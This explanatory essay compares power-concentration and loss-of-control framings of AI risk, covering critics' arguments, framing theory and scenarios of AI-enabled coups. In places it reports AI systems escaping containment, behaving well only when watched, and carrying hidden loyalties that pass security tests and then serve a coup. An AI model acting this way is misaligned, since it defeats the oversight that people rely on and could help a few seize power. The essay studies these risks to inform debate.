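# Power concentration and loss of control: how two framings of AI risk compete and combine in public debate

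## What are the two framings, and how can framings compete?

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly have one of two dangers in mind. Some fear that AI will give too much wealth and power to a few individuals, companies or states. Others fear that humans will lose control of AI systems. Each warning has its own framing, which is a way of presenting a problem, its causes and what people should do about it. The campaigners, researchers and politicians who use the two framings often want the attention of the same public, donors and legislators, and they disagree about whether the other framing helps or hinders them.

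Both framings can draw on the same product launch. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. The general public got Claude Fable 5, while only vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In the power-concentration framing, a private company was choosing which organisations could use its strongest tools. Within a week of the launch, Stanciuc wrote in *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?* (2026) that the software had become unavailable "on the say-so of a single government" and that the precedent would outlast the order. According to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

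A reader worried about loss of control would focus on a different part of what Anthropic published about the same launch. In its announcement, the company reported the results of an automated test for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping a user to misuse the model. Anthropic found a low level of such behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier model, and expected the same of Fable 5. This reader wants to know whether such a test would catch a model that behaves well only when watched, and what happens if a stronger successor fails it. They care much less about who holds the login details. A reader worried about concentration of power would take little comfort in a perfectly obedient model, because it would obey whoever has it.

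### Definitions

The power-concentration framing presents AI risk as a few people, firms or states gaining outsized wealth or control through AI. The loss-of-control framing presents it as AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. This second framing usually starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The most severe danger it covers is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

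Specialists disagree on how much "loss of control" covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the report described current systems as not yet capable of this, though improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously. But by November, more than two dozen sources had described unreleased models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests at leading AI companies, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI.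 It proposed three degrees instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These differences matter when reading polls, because one person who fears losing control of AI may be thinking of a program that ignores an instruction, while another may be thinking of human extinction.

The power-concentration framing has a similar problem. Its users often speak of "justice", and that word runs together three things.

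Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, deepfakes or job loss. Economic inequality concerns how income and wealth are divided, above all between workers and the owners of capital. Computer Weekly cites a January 2024 International Monetary Fund assessment, which found that AI will "likely worsen overall inequality" unless policymakers act. The claim that AI could lead to extreme concentration of political power is much stronger. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for such concentration: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe).

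That third claim depends on people losing leverage over their rulers, and has little to do with machines rebelling. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse, stall or strike. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* assumes for the sake of argument that AI does what its operators want. The danger it describes is that people lose their leverage once AI does the work, and that AI agents could be far more loyal than any civil servant. A self-reinforcing research lead could then put one actor so far ahead that the others can't catch up.

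These three things can occur separately. A teenager with a deepfake tool can do real harm without gaining power over society. A company could grow enormously rich while courts and elections still constrain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. So a voter's anger about layoffs is weak evidence that they worry about an entrenched ruling clique, even though a campaigner may count both as support.

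The line between the two main framings is not entirely clear. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem, and it observes in *Extreme power concentration* that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could also let the humans in charge of AI seize it. Gradual disempowerment, in which people cede influence to AI bit by bit across the economy and politics, fits neither framing neatly.

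### What a framing does

Sociologists developed most of the vocabulary for this subject by studying protest movements. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed that research and described three tasks that a movement's framing has to perform: identifying a problem and assigning blame for it, proposing a remedy and a plan for reaching it, and giving people a reason to act. The two AI framings offer different diagnoses, remedies and reasons to act.

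| Task | Power-concentration framing | Loss-of-control framing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A few people, firms or states gain outsized wealth or control through AI, which may work just as they intend | AI systems act against human intentions, and developers build them faster than they learn to control them |
| Remedy | Spread access and ownership; put companies and governments under outside checks | Slow or halt development; test models and hold back dangerous ones |
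| Motivation | Act while workers, voters and courts still have leverage | Act while people can still correct or switch off the systems |

The rows depend on each other. Benford and Snow note that a diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable, so a dispute over causes can become a dispute over laws. They add that people who agree on a problem often disagree about whom to blame for it. The two columns differ most on blame. The power-concentration framing has a human opponent who gains from the problem. In the loss-of-control framing, nobody needs to intend harm, so campaigners who want an opponent have to look for one, usually among the companies racing to build the systems. People can also direct their anger at someone other than those they hold responsible. Benford and Snow discuss a comparison of farmers' protests, by Klandermans and colleagues, in which Dutch farmers blamed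 the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

Being clear about the first two tasks seems to help. Cress and Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities and traced six combinations of conditions that led to success. A robust diagnosis or remedy was the most persistent condition, and no other appeared in more than three of the six. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter, contrasts a vague framing, "homelessness" blamed on "the government", with a usable one, bad conditions in shelters and a demand that service providers fix them. Benford and Snow caution that one study of this kind settles little. Still, "AI" blamed on "Big Tech" or on "the race" looks closer to the vague example, and both framings of AI risk have versions like that.

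Efforts to motivate people can backfire. Benford found that stressing the severity and urgency of the nuclear danger weakened disarmament activists' sense that they could do anything about it. Both AI framings also rely on severity and urgency.

### Why some framings persuade

Researchers call a framing resonant when its audience finds it believable and relevant to their lives. Three of the sources of resonance that Benford and Snow describe matter most for AI.

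Framings compete partly on credible evidence, meaning that people can point to something in the world as a sign that the claim holds, whether or not it is true. Users of the power-concentration framing can point to the market for AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the value of AI chips sold in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures show that an industry is concentrated, but not that a majority of people will lose their political say. Officials have been less receptive to the loss-of-control framing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, reports that policy circles often treat the subject as closer to science fiction. Accounts such as the one Mills published nine months later give users of this framing more evidence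 to point to.

Audiences also judge a framing by who presents it. Speakers are more persuasive when they have status and expertise, and when their actions match their words, although Benford and Snow found little research on consistency. AI companies are in an awkward position because their staff know the systems best but also profit from them. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, and that both had released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public in the same fortnight. The problem affects both framings. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was worried about a few powerful players controlling AI, though OpenAI is one of those players.

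A framing should also move more people if it matches their daily experience than if it seems abstract or distant. This appears to favour the power-concentration framing, since most people have had an employer or a landlord, and few have encountered a machine that pursues its own goals. But the advantage probably belongs to the framing's milder parts, such as layoffs, because a small group that rules permanently through loyal AI is about as remote from ordinary life as a rogue system is.

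### Bridging, extension and disputes

A movement can adjust its framing to reach more people. In frame bridging, it links two compatible but previously separate framings. For example, a group worried about runaway AI and a group worried about monopoly might issue a joint demand. In frame extension, it widens its message to include the concerns of groups it wants to recruit. The group worried about runaway AI might start talking about jobs to win over trade unions.

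Extension can cause quarrels about ideological purity, efficiency and turf, according to studies cited by Benford and Snow. Babb found that members of the US labour movement of 1866 to 1886 widened its message in ways that leaders could not accept. Such conflicts within a movement, over the cause of the problem, the remedy or how to present it, are called frame disputes. Movements can survive them. US opponents of the death penalty split into a wing that sought abolition and a wing of litigators who tried to save their clients one at a time, but each still considered the other indispensable.

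### Four ways the framings can relate

Crowding out happens when attention to one danger reduces the concern, coverage, money or policy effort given to another. The accusation is common in AI debates. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker's claim that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts from present dangers. This is a causal claim, and the speaker's conviction does not establish it. It also differs from the claim that the other danger is overblown. An opinion piece in Asia Times calls the focus on losing control to superintelligent systems "misplaced" and names the concentration of informational power in a few companies and states as the more serious risk. That assessment could be correct even if neither framing drew attention away from the other.

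Each framing could also make people more receptive to the other, or the two could gain and lose support independently. These two possibilities are easy to confuse. If worry about both dangers rises after an alarming product launch, one worry may have increased the other, or the launch may have raised each separately.

Finally, the framings can conflict over remedies, even among people who take both dangers seriously. Mills reports that some see a solution in keeping the most capable models inside the top AI companies. That responds to fears about loss of control but worsens fears about power concentration. It may not even prevent loss of control, since an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes instead that no company be allowed to use a model to build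 its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He defends this partly as a way to improve alignment, so people who worry mainly about loss of control could also want wider access.

Any of these relations can hold at one level but not at another. A person can become more worried about both dangers at the same time. But an issue's salience is how high people rank it among the problems that matter to them, so it can rise only if another issue falls. Researchers who ask people how worried they are could therefore find no crowding out, even where they would find some by asking for a ranking.

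News coverage is more limited than people's capacity to worry, because editors have a limited number of reporters and limited front-page space. Whether researchers can detect competition for coverage also depends on how they sort the stories. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study that divided AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that society should speed AI up), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. None of the four is concentration of power, so a researcher using this scheme could detect competition between existential risk and immediate societal risks but could not measure the power-concentration framing separately.

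A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between grants, but over time a dramatic warning may bring in donors who would otherwise have given to neither cause. Committee time in a legislature is limited, but one bill can include provisions that address both fears, and lawmakers may pass it even while the groups behind it keep quarrelling. An experiment on individual readers therefore doesn't show what happens in a newsroom, a foundation or a parliament.

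### When a broader framing recruits more groups

The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht offered a hypothesis about when combining framings works. A framing that covers more problems can address more kinds of group and has more power to mobilise them, as long as the problems are "plausibly connected to one another", in the words Benford and Snow quote. Otherwise the message becomes overextended.

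The idea came from two protest campaigns in West Berlin, described in *Mesomobilization Contexts* (Gerhards and Rucht, 1991). In 1987, 140 groups signed the call to demonstrate against Ronald Reagan's visit, and about 50,000 people marched. In 1988, 133 groups called for a demonstration against a congress of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and about 80,000 people came. The leaflet against Reagan dealt mainly with arms and the danger of war. The leaflet against the congress covered many more problems, including debt, hunger, the destruction of rainforests, the burden on women and unemployment at home, and attributed them all to a single unjust economic order.

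Each group then linked its own concerns to the shared message. Peace groups argued that injustice destabilises the world and ends in war. Trade unions argued that devaluing poor countries' currencies made those countries less able to buy imports, which would lead to job losses in rich countries. Neighbourhood groups objected to the cordons and traffic controls they expected the Berlin government to impose during the congress to protect bankers, whom they held responsible for exploitation and hunger.

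The numbers give the hypothesis only modest support. The broader framing attracted slightly fewer groups, and 22 of its 133 came from outside Berlin. Gerhards and Rucht argue that the congress was a newer and harder subject, so an equal turnout of groups counts as a greater success. But the congress campaign also had paid organisers, and its preparation involved 475 recorded meetings and actions, against 81 for the other campaign. The results also vary by type of group. The share of Berlin's women's groups that signed rose from 10% to 17%, and the share of its Third World groups rose from 29% to 57%. The share of ecological groups fell from 8% to 7%, although only the second leaflet had taken up their cause. Only five or six ecological groups signed either time, too few to be strong evidence. Both leaflets drew on familiar left-wing theory, which probably kept recruitment within the left.

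The condition about plausible connection is hard to meet for AI, because owners who want to rule through AI need it to obey them, and loss of control means that it does not. A campaigner who warns of both outcomes needs a cause that could lead to either. One candidate is that a few companies make decisions about powerful systems that outsiders cannot inspect or stop, while nobody knows how reliably those systems will obey. The hypothesis predicts that the two warnings together will attract a wider coalition than either could alone if audiences accept that link, but a campaign that adds the second danger risks overextending its message if they do not.

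## Why do critics say that loss-of-control warnings serve the powerful?

Many opponents of corporate power think that warnings about losing control of AI strengthen the companies that build it. They say the warnings distract people from documented harms, advertise AI products as immensely powerful, make AI companies look like the only competent guardians, and invite regulation that big companies can afford but smaller rivals cannot. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a warning could work as advertising without distracting anyone.

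### How the argument began

The dispute took its present form in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did more than 100 AI professors, as Brauner and Chan pointed out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

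Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton and the March letter by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years. In June Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

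The same month, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in it. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI and investors to fund it, while weakening the case for regulation. The second is that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

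Later in 2023, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted the debate into three camps in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. The "doomsayers" feared extinction, the "reformers" wanted action on bias and exploitation, and the "warriors" spoke of terrorists and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders sided with the reformers but thought society could tackle more than one problem at a time.

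### Distraction from documented harms

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender name wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care among the harms of AI. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accuse corporate laboratories of steering regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary scenarios. They cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

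O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the same bias in official policy. Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but it placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. The UK set up a taskforce that focused mainly on extreme risks. Meanwhile, O'Sullivan writes, warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm still rely on inadequate labour law for protection.

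AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has developed this criticism into a theory of corporate strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with a December 1953 meeting at which US cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future dangers to make current ones look small. As evidence, he cites a change in official language. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning from the May statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules that US companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to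 weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject.

The distraction claim is true only if documented harms received less attention than they would have without the warnings. Kayser-Bril's timeline fits that, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and the speech, and it could have changed officials' minds by itself. Officials may also have had other reasons for weakening the law. The industry fights regulation by presenting it as a barrier to innovation, according to *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group studying the power of technology companies. That argument does not depend on warnings about extinction.

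Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages about future risks, and legislation about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

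They find the causal step weak throughout. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Politicians kept working on present harms: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Some executives even make the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention, which is an odd thing for him to say if talk of the far future protects his company. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction could occur. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter.)

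Their evidence about legislation is less conclusive than it looks. They cite the topics covered in Biden's order to show that politicians still cared about present harms, but O'Sullivan, who asks which provisions had force, cites the same order to show neglect. Neither side knows what the order would have contained if nobody had warned of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individual readers, and data on news coverage and funding, come closer to testing whether such warnings have an effect.

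A more philosophical version of the argument does not depend on corporate tactics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out AlgorithmWatch's position, which is milder than Kayser-Bril's. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that work on present and future dangers could in theory complement each other. They say the problem comes from longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm.

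This is a good objection to people who reason that way, but many warnings don't depend on concern for the far future. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Loi and colleagues separately object that such figures are personal judgements about unprecedented events and only look like measurements. They add that longtermists neglect another route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

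The economist Daron Acemoglu makes the strongest case for worrying about concentrated power first. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), he asks readers to imagine the year before AI systems first act on their own. By then the systems will be extremely capable, and some company or government will control them. It could deliberately use perfectly obedient AI to destroy democracy, or, if it is a company, damage democracy unintentionally by enriching its shareholders. This is a good reason to worry about concentrated power at least as early as about rogue machines. But Acemoglu's scenario assumes that humans have full control until AI systems start acting on their own. If control instead weakens gradually, both dangers grow during the same years.

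### Advertising the product

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that warnings about existential risk have a similar effect to promises that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and the promises keep money flowing to the few companies with enough data and computing power to pursue it. The warnings help too, according to the institute, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and support the idea that the US must keep them from China. The institute compares this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. Acemoglu also thinks that talk of superintelligence helps the industry attract talent and investment.

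This claim requires the warnings to attract more customers and investors than they frighten away, which nobody cited here has measured. The events of September 2026 suggest that warnings can do AI companies serious harm. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Few companies would want their advertising to lead to such legislation. But a company can lose voters' support and still gain investors, so the episode does not refute the claim.

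Critics who call the warnings hype are also saying that they are exaggerated. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" in 2024, and in 2025 AI Now cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The Magic 8 Ball comparison has become less convincing. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped an isolated test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The survey result is compatible with the warnings, because a system can become dangerous without matching humans at everything, and researchers can find methods other than scaling.

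### The only competent guardians

O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as "reluctant guardians" who protect civilisation from a technology that might destroy it. AI Now adds that the more abstract the danger, the more power shifts to people with technical skills. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Talk of AGI reduces these nurses and parents to bystanders, although they know more than engineers about wards and schools.

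The companies' own proposals give this claim some support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators have "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading companies' models, and that the companies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Much of this plan would depend on what the companies agreed among themselves, though he has also called for government regulation. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, judged these solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

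However, the claim applies to loss-of-control warnings in general only if they make people trust the companies more, and many now reduce that trust. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and anyone who believes him has a reason to take that job away from Anthropic. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that executives owe their influence to such warnings. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates in their fields while playing down dangers, so wealth may be enough to give executives influence.

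O'Sullivan's best evidence can support either side. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set their safety mission aside when it clashes with profit. That conclusion could also make someone more worried about loss of control, because a board that cannot remove its chief executive may also be unable to stop a dangerous model.

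### Rules that only incumbents can afford

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular of the cynical explanations, though he rejects it. Schneier and Sanders argued in 2023 that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for rules that would be expensive to follow and would probably protect leading companies from start-ups. On the left, Atal Ahmadzai wrote in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that corporations were stirring up panic to invite regulation that protects existing power. On the right, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, linked the September warnings to a push for new regulations.

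The claim holds only if leading companies want such rules, the rules hurt their rivals more than them, and warnings about loss of control help get the rules passed. The evidence that leading companies want such rules is mixed. Schneier and Sanders themselves report that large US companies lobbied to exempt their general-purpose AI from the EU's tightest requirements. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of his reasons was that it could burden California's AI companies.

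The second condition depends on how legislators write the rule. A licence that every developer must buy would favour rich companies. A rule that applies only to models trained with enormous computing power affects those companies first, and Biden's order put its strongest obligations on such models. On the third condition, Schneier and Sanders attribute the push for costly rules to the group they call "warriors", whose arguments are about criminals and terrorists. Their example therefore provides little evidence about people who fear that AI will escape human control.

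The guardianship and capture claims are also hard to reconcile. O'Sullivan writes that the guardian's role requires "minimal regulation", whereas critics who allege capture say that companies want more regulation. A company could, without contradiction, oppose rules that bind it and support rules that bind its competitors. But a critic who makes this accusation has to show which rules the company supported and whom they would have burdened, and few of the essays do.

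### What motives can and cannot show

Even if some executives warn of catastrophe for selfish reasons, the catastrophe could still happen. The philosopher Huw Price made this point against *Nature*, first with Matthew Connelly in July 2023 and then in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Nature* had called the warnings "fearmongering" and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand. Price replied that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that such high stakes require.

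Price compares the case to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, argued for hours that freezing weather made the launch too dangerous. NASA officials responded with scorn, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at around 1 in 100. Price wants decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on whether their advice is credible.

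That exception matters for AI, because a company's financial interest does affect how far others should trust its word. The natural check is to ask people without such an interest. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Alexander also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an interview that year, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that great companies would emerge in the meantime. His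 remarks suggest that he meant the warning and was also comfortable making money from the danger.

People who warn about loss of control can be independent of the AI companies and still be influenced by other funders. O'Sullivan and AlgorithmWatch both trace funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. Its donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation rooted in the movement, placed a technology adviser with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. Such funding can shape which dangers researchers study. But these donors are not AI companies protecting a market, so critics need a different argument for why their influence would favour the companies.

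Price's reply also leaves part of *Nature*'s complaint unanswered, because the wrong people can dominate the discussion of a real danger. Price writes about extinction, but his principle would seem to apply equally to permanent rule by a small group with loyal AI, which would also be a disaster that nobody could correct.

### The critics in 2025 and 2026

Some critics still make almost the same argument they made in 2023. In May 2026 Bender was still describing the companies' message as "look over here", meant to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) responded to Coxon's resignation by calling the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection. He thinks the deadlier problem is that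 US regulators no longer function.

AI Now has moved the argument further towards power. In *Artificial Power*, it dismisses the question of whether ChatGPT is useful and asks instead whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society. That objection would hold whether the models proved dangerous or harmless.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of longtermism, now combines the two dangers. In 2025 Torres was "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" position and considered one widely discussed scenario of AI catastrophe mostly science fiction. In the September 2026 article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres accused AI companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people". These positions are compatible, since someone can think a technology extremely dangerous without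 accepting the standard argument that it will kill everyone. But the emphasis has changed from the distraction argument, in which talk of danger helps the companies, to the argument that the danger makes their lack of a public mandate worse.

A commentary in Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, takes a similar position. It accepts that AI systems have pursued their objectives by methods their creators neither anticipated nor controlled, but asks "aligned with whom?", because a system that obeyed a dictator or a profit-seeking corporation would not serve humanity. Critics who argue this way can demand that companies prove they can control their systems and also insist that companies not decide alone what those systems are for.

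## Why is the AI safety field divided over who controls AI?

Asking whom AI should be aligned with assumes that developers can align it with anyone, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether they can. Some now treat a takeover by a few people with obedient AI as a catastrophe in its own right, alongside a takeover by AI itself. Others think that nobody will control superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything), and that arguing over who should control it encourages a race to build it.

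### From rogue AI to human power grabs

The usual argument about misalignment is that developers build AI that surpasses humans, the AI has goals that conflict with theirs, and it seizes power for itself. The argument about human power grabs starts the same way, but the AI obeys a small group and seizes power for them. Anyone who already believes that superhuman AI could overthrow a government therefore needs only a small change of premise to start worrying about coups.

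The researcher Ajeya Cotra worries about both loss of control and power concentration. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's military eventually to depend on AI for protection against other AI-run militaries. Training could give these systems reasons to undermine human control, and misaligned American and Chinese systems might even cooperate against both governments. But she thinks the situation would be "extremely precarious" even without misalignment, particularly if AI starts to speed up AI research. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, and such a speed-up could widen that gap.

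In April 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a detailed account of the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI systems that outperform top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are vulnerable.

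One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. A head of state could press for military systems that put their commands above the law, and countries competing with each other could rush those systems into service. Loyal AI in the civil service could carry out surveillance, censorship and propaganda on a scale that human officials could not. After a coup, AI workers would make strikes ineffective, and the new ruler could even replace the people who had helped carry it out.

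AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law while advancing the interests of whoever had tampered with them. Military robots could pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Davidson and colleagues worry most about leaders inside AI projects. A chief executive who had already replaced employees with loyal AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal too, and no other human would need to know. That generation would then help design its successors.

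The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. Without tampering with a model, a few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best models with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI could not spread through the whole state.

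No such coup has happened, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI will be able to do and on the history of ordinary coups. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene, but also that mature democracies almost never have coups.

### Beyond coups

Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought authors, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, first published in April 2025 and updated that December. Beyond coups, the profile argues that economic forces could make a small group rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and that people could lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less self-interest in keeping its citizens healthy and educated.

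Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its systems match human scientists at AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. The council's AI advisers all run on Apex technology and subtly favour the company. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex and a second company could seize control outright, but they don't need to, because every important decision already favours them.

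The field that studies this danger is small. In its profile, 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations, and as of September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Even so, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or set off a "scramble for power" in which people try to take control because they expect others to. The charity therefore recommends less adversarial language and considers "power concentration" milder than "power grabs", although it has also used the harsher phrase in a title, *AI-enabled power grabs*.

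### How likely is a human takeover?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The pseudonymous post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 November 2026 and also in Forethought's newsletter. The figure is one person's judgement, combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus warns that the ranges are wide.

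In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which an AI company's leader takes control without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could see the threat and stop it. If this is right, campaigners who suspect only technology companies are paying too little attention to governments.

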